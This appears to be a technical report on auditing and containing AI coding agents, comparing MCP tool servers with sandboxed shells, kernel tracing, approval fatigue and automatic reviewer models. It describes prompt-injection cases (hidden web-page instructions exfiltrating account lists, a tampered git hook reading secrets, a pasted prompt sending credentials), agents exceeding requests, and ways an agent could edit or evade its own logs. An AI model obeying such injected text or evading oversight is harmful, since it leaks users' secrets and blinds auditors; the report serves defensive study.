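An audit trail is a record that shows what an agent did, on whose behalf and with what result. After a bad pull request, an auditor would want to know who authorised it, what the agent requested, what actually happened, and whether the agent touched anything else. One log is rarely enough to answer all of these questions. For example, *ExecWeave* (Wong and Chen, 2026) points out that a log entry for a shell command doesn't prove that the corresponding process ran.

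### The case for MCP

The most thorough argument for MCP on this point is the October 2026 comparison by Malik and colleagues at Microsoft. It scores the two designs on 14 dimensions, of which MCP wins nine, the command line wins three and two are tied. MCP's wins include the audit trail, access control and compliance. The command line wins on ease of set-up, speed on simple tasks and the model's familiarity with it.

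Malik and colleagues describe an MCP audit trail as a structured record of who did what, when and with what result. For the command line, the only record they consider is the shell's history file. In one of their examples, a company's 50 developers log in to a single MCP server, which sends its log to the company's security monitoring system. If the developers used shells instead, the company would search history files and fill in compliance spreadsheets by hand.

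The comparison is right that shell history is poor evidence. It is a text file that the user's programs can edit, and it doesn't record whether a command succeeded. But nobody has to rely on shell history, because a harness and a sandbox can also keep logs. The comparison assumes an unrestricted shell and leaves these logs out. It also says that a shell agent can't wait for human approval, but Claude Code and Codex can.

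The comparison also overrates MCP. Malik and colleagues cite the NSA's guidance on MCP in the protocol's favour, and treat the lack of similar guidance for shell agents as a sign of risk. But according to that guidance, the MCP specification gives only basic advice on logging and leaves audit requirements to whoever implements it. Many implementations log nothing, or only minimal operational data. The protocol also doesn't define how to connect a session to a person's identity. A server therefore records "who, what, when, result" only if it is built well, and a company that needs to pass an audit has to check that its servers do this.

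Two of the paper's conclusions hold even when the shell is confined and logged. An MCP call has a fixed name, so an auditor can find every use of `create_pull_request` with a simple search. An agent with a shell can open a pull request in many ways, which makes the uses harder to find. A shared remote server also keeps one log for everyone who uses it. To get an equivalent log from shells, a company has to set up logging on every developer's machine.

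### The harness's log

Claude Code can send its log to a company's monitoring system through OpenTelemetry, an open standard for exporting logs and measurements. According to Anthropic's *Monitoring*, this export is off until someone configures it. Once it is on, an action normally produces two events. The `tool_decision` event records whether Claude Code accepted or rejected the request and whether the decision came from a person, a hook or a setting. The `tool_result` event records whether the action succeeded and how long it took.

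Each event has an identifier that links it to the prompt that started the work. It also includes the user's email address if they signed in with a Claude account. If Claude Code uses a direct API key instead, the log identifies only the installation and the session, so the company has to add the person's name itself.

The harness can log shell commands in as much detail as MCP calls. Its log events can include the server, tool and arguments of an MCP call, or the full text of a shell command and whether the model asked to run it outside the sandbox. After a successful `git commit`, they also include the commit's identifier and branch.

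All of this detail depends on a separate setting, `OTEL_LOG_TOOL_DETAILS`. Without it, the log records that a shell command ran but not which one, and it replaces the names of the user's MCP tools with `mcp_tool`. Claude Code also omits prompt text by default. A company that turns on only the export may find its log almost useless for investigating an incident.

Claude Code's log doesn't always show precisely who authorised an action. It records a one-time approval when a user approves a single command, but when a rule allows the command, it records the source only as `config`, which can mean personal settings, company policy, the permission mode or several other things. An auditor can then tell that Claude Code didn't prompt anyone for approval at that moment, but not which rule allowed the command.

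In May, OpenAI (2026) described how it uses similar logs when its own staff work with Codex. Codex exports prompts, approval decisions, tool results, MCP server use, and the connections its network proxy allowed or refused. OpenAI says ordinary security logs help establish what happened, such as a process starting or a file changing, but investigators still have to work out why.

When security software on an OpenAI employee's computer flags something Codex did, a separate AI agent reads the Codex logs. It looks at the original request, the approvals, the tool activity and any network blocks, and sends its analysis to the security team, which decides whether the event was expected behaviour, a harmless mistake or a real problem. OpenAI also uses the logs to see how often the sandbox blocks commands and where its rules need adjusting. OpenAI gives no figures for how often the AI agent's analysis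 is right.

The user's prompt only partly explains why an agent acted, because hidden text in a web page may have led the model to choose a particular command. To establish that, an auditor needs the text the model read. Claude Code's log events include the size of a tool's result but not file contents. The session transcript on the developer's machine contains more, but Claude Code deletes transcripts after 30 days unless someone changes the setting.

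### What the proxy adds

An egress proxy can record which hosts the agent's commands contacted and which connections it refused. The refused connections may be the most useful entries in the log. For example, if `npm install` tries to reach an unfamiliar server, the attempt suggests a malicious package, even though the proxy blocked it.

Without TLS termination, the log contains only hostnames. With it, a proxy could log the method and path of each request as well.

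The proxy does not record traffic from anything Claude Code runs outside the sandbox, such as hooks and local MCP servers. If a Codex user turns on network access without the proxy, there is no proxy log. OpenAI's own rules let Codex run some read-only `gh` commands outside the sandbox, and the harness's log may be the only record of them.

Blocked file access is harder to trace. When the sandbox refuses a write, the program gets an error. If the program ignores the error and finishes normally, the harness may log the command as a success.

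### Tracing files and processes in the kernel

A harness's log usually shows nothing between the start and end of a command. Kernel tracing can record what happens in between. On Linux, the usual method is eBPF, which lets an administrator attach small programs to points in the kernel, such as where it starts a process or opens a file. The kernel checks these programs before it loads them, and the observed software needs no changes.

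Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSight*, use eBPF to record two streams of events. One is the agent's traffic with the model, which AgentSight copies from the encryption library in readable form. The other consists of the processes, files and connections of the agent and everything it starts. AgentSight then looks for connections between the two:

- The process descends from the agent.
- The action came within 100 to 500 milliseconds of a response from the model.
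- The response contains the same filename, web address or command as the action.

A second model reads the combined trace and looks for actions that don't fit the task. In one test, an agent had to build a C project whose README file led it to a web page with hidden instructions. The agent followed them and sent the system's list of user accounts to an outside server. AgentSight captured the sequence from the web page to the upload and reduced 521 events to 37. The second model identified the sequence as an attack. A single staged test doesn't show how many attacks AgentSight would miss or how many false alarms it would raise.

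#### Effects that come later

AgentSight can lose track of an action if its effect comes later. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu et al., 2026) gives the example of an agent that follows an attacker's instructions and schedules a malicious script to run every hour. The operating system's scheduler starts the script an hour later. The scheduler doesn't descend from the agent, and far more than half a second has passed, so AgentSight can't connect the two events.

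AgentLoupe labels each interaction with the model. The label passes to any file the agent writes as a result, and then to any process that opens the file, even long after the agent has stopped. In the test, this traced the script's network connection to the interaction that created the script. It also worked when one session planted an instruction in `AGENTS.md`, a file of guidance for coding agents, and a later session followed it. A sandbox can't prevent all such delayed effects, so tracing them is valuable. But Bao and colleagues tested only these two cases and haven't measured how often labels spread to unrelated activity or fail to spread when they should.

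*Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) follows files and processes in a similar way, without recording prompts. It reconstructed the expected chain of events in all 30 runs of each set-up tested. It misses some ways of reading and writing files, such as mapping them into memory, and its labels are lost on reboot.

#### How much tracing slows the work

| System | Measured by | Work in the test | Extra running time |
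|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSight | Zheng and colleagues | Three tasks in Claude Code | 0.4–4.9% |
| AgentSight | Bao and colleagues | Three similar tasks | 1.7–4.5% |
| AgentLoupe | Bao and colleagues | The same three tasks | 4.5–8.0% |
| Agent-Warden | Cui and colleagues | Artificial bursts of file and process activity | 0.2–3.5% |
| ExecWeave's portable collector | Wong and Chen | Artificial file and process activity | 62–409% |

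The figures for AgentSight and AgentLoupe come from only three to five runs per task. A model's response time can easily vary by a few per cent between runs, so the exact numbers mean little. Together, though, the results suggest that eBPF tracing adds too little overhead to be an obstacle for most coding work.

ExecWeave's portable collector is much slower because it doesn't use eBPF. It checks the running processes at intervals so that it can work on Windows and macOS as well as Linux. Wong and Chen measured it only on Linux. It also misses processes that start and finish between checks. With child processes that lasted about 16 milliseconds, it found 18 out of 30 when it checked every 20 milliseconds and none when it checked every 500.

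ExecWeave can also connect a command to the wrong process. It makes a connection only if exactly one process fits, but if the collector missed the right process and recorded a similar one, the similar one may be the only fit. Wong and Chen therefore label every connection it makes between a command and a process as an inference, and they consider "unknown" better than a wrong attribution.

### One pull request in three logs

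Suppose Ana asks an agent to fix a crash on empty searches and open a pull request. The agent edits the code, uploads the branch with `git push` and opens the pull request. Ana doesn't know that someone has tampered with a git hook that runs before each push. The hook now reads `.env`, which holds the project's passwords, and tries to contact an outside server.

If the agent opens the pull request through GitHub's remote MCP server, the log of MCP calls might contain this entry:

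```
user       ana@acme.example
decision   accept (one-time approval)
tool       github / create_pull_request
arguments  owner=acme  repo=widget  head=fix-empty-query  base=main
success    true
```

The MCP log entry is easy to read. It shows that Ana approved a request to open a pull request from one named branch to another, and that the server reported success. But the log contains nothing about the push or the hook, because the agent pushed the branch through the shell.

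The call log doesn't show what the server did to carry out the request. Wong and Chen note that local records of a remote MCP server end at the network connection. A local server can be just as opaque to anyone who has only the call log. *AgentKernel* (2026) warns that a malicious tool can pass every check on its parameters and still start other programs or use resources it never declared.

If the agent uses `gh` in a sandbox, the harness and the proxy might record this:

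```
harness  ana@acme.example  accept (config)
         git push origin fix-empty-query                success
proxy    github.com                                     allowed
proxy    stats.example.net                              denied
harness  ana@acme.example  accept (one-time approval)
         gh pr create --title "Handle empty queries"
           --body "Fixes the crash" --head fix-empty-query   success
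proxy    api.github.com                                 allowed
```

The refused connection now shows that something went wrong during the push, but the log doesn't identify the program that tried to connect or what it tried to send. The `gh` command is almost as readable as the MCP call, though it doesn't name the repository or the target branch. If the agent had put the request in a Python script, the log might contain only the script's name. The proxy's last line would have been the same if the agent had merged the pull request.

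A system-call trace of the same shell session, reduced to the relevant lines, might look like this:

```
git push origin fix-empty-query
    start    .git/hooks/pre-push
        read     .env
        connect  local proxy
gh pr create ...
    connect  local proxy
```

The trace identifies the hook and the file it read. The hook could reach the network only through the proxy, so the auditor has to match times in the trace and the proxy log to see where it tried to connect. Even then, the fact that the hook read a file and opened a connection doesn't prove that it tried to send the passwords. The trace also doesn't show why the agent ran these commands. According to *Autonomous Action Runtime Management(AARM)* (2026), a proposed specification for controlling agents, kernel monitoring can enforce fixed bans but can't determine whether an action fits what the user intended.

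| What the auditor wants to know | MCP call log | Shell and proxy log | System-call trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who authorised the pull request | Ana, by a one-time approval | Ana, by a one-time approval | Only the account that ran the programs |
| What the agent requested | A named operation with its arguments | The text of the command | The program and its options |
| What happened on Ana's machine | Nothing | Commands, their success and the hosts contacted | Processes, files and connections |
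| What happened at GitHub | The server's reply | Whether `gh` reported success | Nothing |
| What else the agent's commands touched | Nothing | One refused host | The hook and `.env` |

To see what happened at GitHub, the auditor has to look at the pull request itself. In either design, GitHub lists it under Ana's account because the agent used her login, so the auditor also needs the harness's log to establish that the agent opened it.

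An action may have succeeded even if the agent never receives a reply. For example, the connection may drop after GitHub has created a pull request but before the agent gets the response. Agent libOS, the runtime described by Zhang, therefore records each request it is about to send, then records the outcome afterwards. If it crashes in between, it marks the outcome as unknown and doesn't blindly resend the request.

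A company can make the logs easier to combine by having Claude Code pass an identifier to each shell command. A program that keeps its own OpenTelemetry records can then attach them to the command that started it. The program has to support this, so the method suits a company's own scripts.

### Volume and secrets

Kernel traces grow quickly. When Zheng and colleagues monitored six coding agents working together, 3,153 events remained after AgentSight had merged related ones. ExecWeave's collector wrote about 2 MB per second in a test that read and wrote files constantly. A real agent should produce less because it spends much of its time waiting for a model. A company could reasonably keep its harness and proxy logs for months and reserve full traces for unattended or high-risk sessions.

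Detailed logs can also contain secrets. A database password typed in a command ends up in the harness's log, and the arguments of an MCP call might include the whole text of a private email. ExecWeave's records can contain prompts, source code and model responses, and Wong and Chen warn that keeping them on the user's machine doesn't make them harmless. Masking credentials helps keep tokens out of these logs too.

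Leaving out the details protects secrets but makes the log less useful. The NSA recommends recording the exact parameters of every tool call, the identities involved and, where possible, a cryptographic hash of the result. The hash, a short value computed from the data, lets an auditor check whether a file or reply matches the one the agent received, even if the log doesn't contain a copy.

Claude Code's length limits can also remove evidence from the log. Claude Code cuts each tool argument at 512 characters and a call's arguments at about 4,000 in total, so the log may not contain the full description of a pull request.

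### Can the agent alter or avoid the record?

If the log of an agent's actions is kept on the developer's machine, the agent may be able to edit it with its built-in file tools or with commands that run outside the sandbox. Storing checksums beside the log doesn't solve the problem, because whoever can change the log can change the checksums too.

Sending the log to another machine while the agent works is safer. Claude Code does this every five seconds by default once someone has set up the export. An administrator can fix the destination so that developers can't redirect the log, but they can still turn the export off unless the administrator also fixes the choice of exporter.

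A remote tool server has an advantage because it keeps its log on a separate machine, where the agent's commands can't edit it. A company can get the same protection for a shell by running the proxy on a separate machine.

Kernel tracing is also harder for the agent to interfere with. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) explains that eBPF programs run in the kernel, isolated from the process they monitor. This protection depends on the agent lacking administrator rights over the same kernel. A tracer on the host can cover a container, but a microVM needs one inside it. The agent can use `sudo` in Docker's microVMs, so it might be able to switch the tracer off.

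An agent can also act through an interface that nobody logs. A log of MCP calls is complete only if the agent has no other route to the service, as the GitHub experiment by Alier Forment and colleagues showed. The harness's own logs can also have gaps. *Codex CLI Observability* (2026) reports that in April 2026, Codex exported no logs when another program used it as an MCP server.

GitHub's list of pull requests can help a company find these gaps. If a pull request has no matching entry in the harness's log, either a person opened it or an agent used a route that the log doesn't cover.

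## Which design is easier to set up and live with?

A sandbox takes some effort to configure, but then lets an agent do most of its work without interrupting the user. A remote tool server is quicker to connect, but the agent can do only what the server's author has provided. A local tool server has the same limitation and is also another program to install, update and trust.

Without a sandbox or some other substitute, both designs depend on the user to approve the agent's actions, and people do this badly.

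### Approval fatigue

Anthropic's usage data shows approval fatigue, also called permission fatigue. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that users approved about 93 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97 per cent by August 2026. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. But users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, which suggests they do object when they stop to read.

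Anthropic also tested this directly by paying 1,053 professional testers to take part in a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced one permission prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent when the request came early in a session and about 5 per cent when it came after 50 or more prompts. The testers may have been less careful than usual because they weren't working on their own projects, but that doesn't explain why refusals were less common later in the session.

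*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports an independent survey of 203 developers, in which 64 per cent said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, the figure was still 61 per cent. Developers gave the least scrutiny to requests to use the internet, outside services or connected tools, so giving an agent named tools doesn't ensure that its requests are closely reviewed.

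Knowing about the risks doesn't seem to make developers review requests more closely either. In the same survey, 70 per cent of developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved something without close review, compared with 43 per cent of the others. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much people used agents, which they needed to do because heavy users may both hear of more problems and approve more requests.

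In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked 107 practitioners how they handle permission requests. About 48 per cent said they read them carefully, 34 per cent skimmed them and 21 per cent approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

A policy with too many approval prompts can end up looser than one with few, because many users avoid the prompts by granting broad permissions. In June 2026, about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands, according to Anthropic. Many of these rules covered interpreters such as Python, which can run almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with most approvals turned off. OpenAI found a "sizable minority" of users in its internal traffic who allowed every command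 beginning with `python`.

### How much a sandbox reduces the prompts

When Anthropic introduced Claude Code's sandbox in October 2025, it reported that sandboxing had cut permission prompts by 84 per cent in internal use.

The figure measures only interruptions. Turning off every prompt would reduce them by 100 per cent, so the reduction is only useful if the sandbox limits what commands can do without approval. Anthropic did not publish a comparison of the damage agents did with and without the sandbox. Its engineers may also have configured the sandbox better than a typical user would.

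OpenAI's *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes an illustrative sample of 10,000 Codex actions from the company's own use. Of these, 9,280 ran inside the sandbox without approval and 720 needed to go beyond it. The share of actions that needed no approval isn't comparable with Anthropic's 84 per cent, but it also suggests that a sandbox can handle most routine work.

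For an agent that works for hours, 720 requests are still far too many for a person to answer. Both companies now offer a second model that answers them instead.

### Letting a second model approve actions

#### What each reviewer checks

Codex's reviewer, Auto-review, handles requests that would otherwise go to the user. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, these include running a command outside the sandbox, reaching a blocked host, editing a file outside the workspace and making some tool-server calls. The reviewer does not check actions the sandbox already allows.

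Claude Code's auto mode works even with the sandbox off, so its classifier has more to review. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, file reads, searches and edits inside the project run without review. The classifier checks most other actions, including shell commands, web requests and calls to tool servers. A quick first pass lets most of them through, and the classifier reasons at more length about the rest.

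The two reviewers also work from different information. The Claude Code classifier reads the user's messages and the actions the agent requests, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. Anthropic leaves out the explanations so that the agent can't talk the classifier into approving a bad action, and the results because they may contain hostile text. Without the results, the classifier can't tell, for example, whether the agent looked up the name of a job it is trying to cancel or made it up. The Codex reviewer also reads shortened tool results and can run read-only checks, as *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) explains. This gives it more evidence, but also exposes it to more text that an attacker may have written.

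#### What happens after a refusal

In both products, the agent receives the reviewer's reason for refusing a request and an instruction to find a safer approach. In OpenAI's sample, the reviewer refused 7 of the 720 requests. The agent found another way in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three.

Codex interrupts the agent after its reviewer refuses three actions in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews. Claude Code goes back to asking the user after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, and in unattended use it stops altogether. If Codex's reviewer crashes or times out, the action does not run. A Codex user can approve a refused action for one retry, but the reviewer checks it again and may still refuse it.

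#### How often the reviewers are wrong

These are each company's own early results. The companies used different tests, so the columns can't be used to rank the products.

| | Codex Auto-review | Claude Code auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable actions refused | 0.9% of requests to leave the sandbox | 0.4% of 10,000 real actions |
| Actions that exceeded the user's request, but that the reviewer allowed | 9.7% of synthetic cases | 17% of 52 real cases |
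| Attacks allowed | 0.7% of synthetic prompt injections | 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to steal data |

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the branch's history on the server. Users can reduce this risk by saying exactly what the agent may change.

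In the study with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands, far more than the testers did. That is good evidence that it works better than an inattentive person. Anthropic acknowledges that auto mode may be worse than someone who checks every action carefully, and still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to production systems.

Anthropic also commissioned the testing company Trajectory Labs to try 72 prompt injections ten times each. No attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83 per cent of attempts succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with Auto-review. But the latest Claude models resisted almost all the attacks without auto mode too, so the test shows little about what the classifier adds. With full access, Codex's rate was 19.03 per cent, so the sandbox and reviewer together seem to have helped. OpenAI has changed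 Auto-review since the test.

A reviewer that relies on the user's intentions also offers weak protection when an attacker fools the user. In an exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher persuaded an employee to paste a malicious prompt into Claude Code. Its routine-looking steps included an instruction to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Anthropic concluded that only limits on files and network access reliably stop this. It has since designed the classifier never to approve sending secrets outside, but the classifier can still make mistakes.

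#### The new default in Claude Code

Since version 2.1.283, Claude Code's terminal and VS Code sessions have started in auto mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). The sandbox is still off by default. A new Claude Code user starts with an automatic reviewer and no sandbox, while a new Codex user starts with a sandbox and answers approval requests personally.

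In auto mode, the classifier would usually decide whether to allow the `npm install` command in the earlier malicious-package example. By default, it allows packages that the project already lists as dependencies, but it can't determine what their installation scripts will do, so the user still needs a sandbox to limit those scripts.

### Programs that break in a sandbox

A sandbox can stop legitimate programs from working, and the error message often doesn't mention the sandbox. Anthropic lists these cases for Claude Code:

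| Program or task | What goes wrong | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Docker | Commands fail | Run selected Docker commands outside the sandbox |
| Most database clients | They can't connect, even to an allowed host | Run the script that needs the database outside the sandbox |
| git over SSH on a Mac | Fetching, pulling and pushing fail | Switch to HTTPS, or run those commands outside the sandbox |
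| `gh`, `gcloud` and Terraform on a Mac | They may fail to verify certificates | Run them outside the sandbox |
| A server on localhost | Commands can't connect to it | Change a setting on a Mac, or run the command outside the sandbox on Linux |
| The test runner Jest | It hangs or fails because of a helper program, watchman | Run Jest without watchman |
| Logging in through a browser on a Mac | The browser doesn't open | Run the command that opens it outside the sandbox |

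On Linux, the localhost problem arises because each sandboxed command's network namespace has its own localhost, the name a program uses to connect to its own machine. If a developer is running a website on port 3000 and asks the agent to test it, the agent's command tries to connect to port 3000 in its own namespace, where nothing is listening. The command can reach a server it started itself, but not the developer's.

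Git over SSH fails on a Mac for a different reason. The sandbox sends the connection through the egress proxy, and on macOS the program that carries it can't log in to the proxy, so adding the git server to the list of allowed hosts doesn't help. On Linux, the connection works once the host is allowed.

Many of the fixes exempt a program from the sandbox, and the exemption is easy to get wrong. In Claude Code, the pattern `docker` matches only the command with no arguments, so the user needs `docker *` or a narrower pattern. If a build script calls Docker internally, the pattern doesn't match and the command still fails. If the agent chains `npm ci` and a Docker command on one line, both stay in the sandbox unless the user has exempted both.

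### Platforms and settings

Codex has a sandbox for native Windows, but Claude Code doesn't. Claude Code's sandbox needs no extra software on a Mac, but Linux users have to install bubblewrap and socat first. A remote tool server avoids these differences because it doesn't run on the user's machine.

Turning on Claude Code's sandbox takes one command, `/sandbox`, but adjusting it can take much longer because Anthropic's guide covers more than 25 settings. Some of them interpret paths differently from settings elsewhere in the product. In the sandbox settings, `/tmp/build` is an absolute path. In a permission rule for file edits, `/tmp/build` is a directory inside the project, and the user has to write `//tmp/build` for the absolute path. A dot means the project directory in a project's settings file, but Claude Code's configuration directory in the user's personal settings file.

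Most people won't need most of these settings, but they will usually have to change the initial ones. Each new tool may require access to another host or directory, which is why Anthropic has called sandboxing "high-maintenance". OpenAI recommends allowing a few narrowly chosen directories and commands when routine work keeps triggering reviews.

### One sandbox for every agent

Someone who uses several agents has to repeat this work for each one, and some agents have no sandbox to configure. Some users therefore run all their agents inside one external tool.

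*Sandboxing OpenCode With Bubblewrap and Anthropic's Sandbox Runtime* describes setting up a sandbox for OpenCode, an agent that works with many companies' models but has no built-in sandbox. When the author asked OpenCode for a banner with the Terraform logo, it searched the machine's whole filesystem for an image. The author now runs it inside sandbox-runtime, the open-source package behind Claude Code's sandbox.

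The first version of the author's settings blocked only `~/.ssh`, which left the rest of the home directory readable. The current version hides the home directory and then restores access to what the agent needs. It lists 14 network destinations, 16 readable locations and 11 writable ones. Allowing `github.com` did not allow `api.github.com`, so subdomains needed their own entries.

The author had to weaken the sandbox considerably to use Nix, a package manager that communicates with a background service through a Unix domain socket. On Linux, sandbox-runtime can only allow all such sockets or none, so the author allowed them all, including any that lead to Docker or the programs that hold login keys.

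nono is another external sandbox. It suits developers whose tools keep files in unusual places, such as a Go compiler cache outside the standard directory. They can list those places once, start each agent through nono and turn off the agent's own sandbox. The external sandbox then covers the whole agent, but it may not protect the same configuration files as the built-in one, so users need to check this before switching.

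### The effort of running tool servers

A remote tool server can be very easy to start using, because the user has no program to install or update. But its owner can change it after the user approves it, as Google did with its Gmail server. Anthropic recommends trying servers from outside its reviewed directory on fake data first.

With a local server, the user can read the code and pin the version, but also has to maintain it. Each service typically needs its own server, with its own dependencies and login. A careful user will want to confine each server too. The OpenCode article describes its author's attempt to put MCP servers in containers, but not every server comes with a container image. For the others, the user has to build an image and keep it up to date.

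Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, originally ran local MCP servers inside a virtual machine. Anthropic found this awkward because updates to the virtual machine could break the servers' dependencies, the servers were harder to audit, and some needed to reach programs on the user's computer, such as databases. Anthropic moved the servers out of the virtual machine and now treats them like any other software the user chooses to install.

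The user also depends on the server's author to provide every operation. If an operation is missing, as with orders on the ServiceNow server, someone has to change the server or find a replacement.

### Which kind of user are you configuring it for?

#### A single developer

For work on local files, a built-in sandbox is easier, since builds and tests need a shell anyway. Codex's sandbox is on by default, and Claude Code's can be turned on with one command on a Mac. Most of the later effort goes into allowing access to package registries and dealing with the occasional program that breaks.

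For outside services, the easier choice depends on which tools already exist. If the service has a good command-line program that works in the sandbox, the developer has no server to maintain. On a Mac, however, GitHub's command-line program, `gh`, may need an exemption from Claude Code's sandbox, so GitHub's remote server could be less trouble. A local server is harder to justify for a service the developer uses only occasionally.

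#### A team with central administration

Central administration spares individual developers much of the configuration. OpenAI's requirements for its own staff limit Codex to sandboxed modes and set the allowed and denied domains. OpenAI also keeps MCP logins in the operating system's credential store. Staff can't override the requirements, but administrators can test different configurations for different teams.

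Administrators can also set Claude Code not to start without its sandbox, but this makes more work for companies with Windows machines. Claude Code then won't start on native Windows, so those developers have to use WSL2 or a container. Developers can still add writable directories and exempted commands in their personal settings, because administrators can't centrally lock either setting.

Automatic review can reduce the remaining work. The health company Garner Health made auto mode the default for its 550 employees and no longer depends on hand-written lists of allowed commands, according to Anthropic. Virtual machines may add other work for administrators. Ordinary endpoint security software can't monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine, so companies that use Cowork have to collect event logs from it separately.

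Remote tool servers suit teams better than individuals because one administrator can run and update a server for everyone, and each developer only has to sign in. Local servers lack this advantage because every machine has its own copy.

#### Someone who doesn't use a terminal

A person who can't read shell commands can't judge whether to approve one. Anthropic gives this as the reason Cowork runs code in a virtual machine instead of relying on the user's approval. The user chooses a folder to share and can make it read-only, or let the agent edit files but not delete them. These choices take far less knowledge than configuring a sandbox by path and hostname.

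For email, calendars and shopping, such a user will normally need ready-made tools, because the alternative is to let the agent write its own requests to each service. Even if those tools are described in plain language, the user's approvals may not be reliable. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this on 113 people from outside the software industry. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass, went beyond what they had asked for.

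People who decided on every action blocked about 60 per cent of the seven unrequested actions. Those who decided only on actions that a model had flagged blocked 54 per cent. A third group first wrote rules for four categories, such as spending money or deleting something, and blocked only about 40 per cent. They had chosen "ask" for 81 per cent of their rules, so they still had to make most decisions themselves, and they approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they saw. No real money or data was at stake, so people might be more careful with their own accounts.

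Even a firm rule may fail if the software doesn't recognise what a tool does. In a separate test, Yan used a model to sort tools by their consequences and simulated rules that banned each type of action. The model failed to block 14 per cent of the tools it should have blocked. Someone who doesn't use a terminal is safer if somebody else has already left out the tools the agent doesn't need.

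## When should the two designs be combined?

An agent that builds software and also works with valuable outside data usually needs both designs, because a sandbox limits what programs can reach and a tool server limits what the agent can ask a service to do. For example, the agent can run `npm test` in a sandbox with no network access, then open a pull request through a tool server that has no tool for merging one. If the server is misconfigured, the tests still have no network access. A gap in the sandbox doesn't add a merge tool to the server, but it might expose a login that lets the agent merge without one.

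Developers can run the tool servers inside a sandbox, let the agent call tools from a program it writes, or use the shell for local work and tool servers for outside services.

### Tool servers inside a sandbox

A sandbox around a local tool server limits the damage that a flaw in the server's code can do. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) drew on published reports to collect 53 known vulnerabilities in 45 servers, so the count doesn't show what share of servers has such flaws.

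A tool's description isn't a reliable guide to its code. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) examines servers where the two don't match, and notes that the cause may simply be outdated documentation. A sandbox limits what the code can do, and those limits still apply when the description is wrong.

The user can put the agent and its servers in one sandbox or give each server its own. With Anthropic's sandbox-runtime, the package behind Claude Code's sandbox, the user does the latter by starting the server through the `srt` command. In Codex's configuration file, this could look like:

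```toml
[mcp_servers.docs]
command = "srt"
args = ["--settings", "/home/ana/docs-sandbox.json", "docs-server"]
```

The settings file lists what the server may access. A documentation server might need access to one host and no write access to the project's directories. According to Anthropic, the runtime won't start if a file specified with `--settings` is missing or invalid. If the user doesn't specify a file and the default one is missing, the runtime starts with built-in limits, so a normal start doesn't mean that the user's own settings are in force.

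Separate sandboxes take more work, but they can keep a server's credentials away from the shell. If the server and the shell share a sandbox, the agent's commands can read any token file that the server can read.

*MCP-SandboxScan* (2026), which describes a WebAssembly sandbox for tools, points out that confining a server doesn't make its output safe, because many agents put that output into the next prompt.

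### Calling tools from a program

With code execution over MCP, the model writes a program that runs in a sandbox and calls the tools as functions. The model reads only what the program returns. Varda and Pai's *Code Mode* introduced Cloudflare's version in September 2025, and Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP* described a similar design that November.

Anthropic gives the example of copying a meeting transcript from Google Drive to a customer's record in Salesforce. With ordinary tool calls, the model reads the transcript and then writes it all out again for the second call. For a two-hour meeting, this could add 50,000 tokens, and the model might make copying mistakes. A program can pass the text directly from one tool to the other.

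#### Expense records that the model never reads

Navid (2025), in *Programmatic tool calling (PTC)*, tests Anthropic's version on a mock expenses system. The tools in the test are not MCP tools, but the method is the same. The user asks which engineers exceeded their quarterly travel budget, normally $5,000. In simplified form, the model's program looks like this:

```python
members = json.loads(await get_team_members({"department": "engineering"}))
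for m in members:
    records = json.loads(await get_expenses(
        {"employee_id": m["id"], "quarter": "Q3"}))
    total = sum(r["amount"] for r in records
                if r["category"] == "travel" and r["status"] == "approved")
    if total > 5000:
        print(m["name"], total)
```

The work then goes as follows:

1. The program calls `get_team_members` and waits while the harness runs the tool. The result goes back to the program, and the model doesn't see it.
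2. The program fetches the expenses of all eight engineers. The records include details such as receipt addresses and approval chains, none of which enter the model's context.
3. The program adds up the approved travel costs and prints the names and totals of the three engineers above $5,000. The model reads these lines.
4. The model writes a second program to check whether the three have larger custom budgets. They don't, so it reports all three.

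When the model called the tools directly and read every record, the job used 110,473 tokens. With the programs, it used 15,919, but the time fell only from 35.4 to 34.9 seconds.

Both methods identified the same three engineers but produced different figures for one total. The model got $6,753.62 by reading the records, while the program calculated $9,177.88. The model correctly added the items it had listed, so it probably overlooked some. One run of each method isn't enough to tell how often this happens, but a program is better suited to adding up a long list.

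#### What the token savings measure

Other published savings come from different comparisons. Carey's *Code Mode* describes a server that Cloudflare released in February 2026 for its whole API. The server's two tools, `search` and `execute`, both accept code. Red Hat's *Code execution with MCP* (2026) tests a server with a single tool, `run_python`.

| Source | What it compares | Ordinary tools | Code |
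|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Copying a transcript from Drive to Salesforce | 150,000 tokens | 2,000 tokens |
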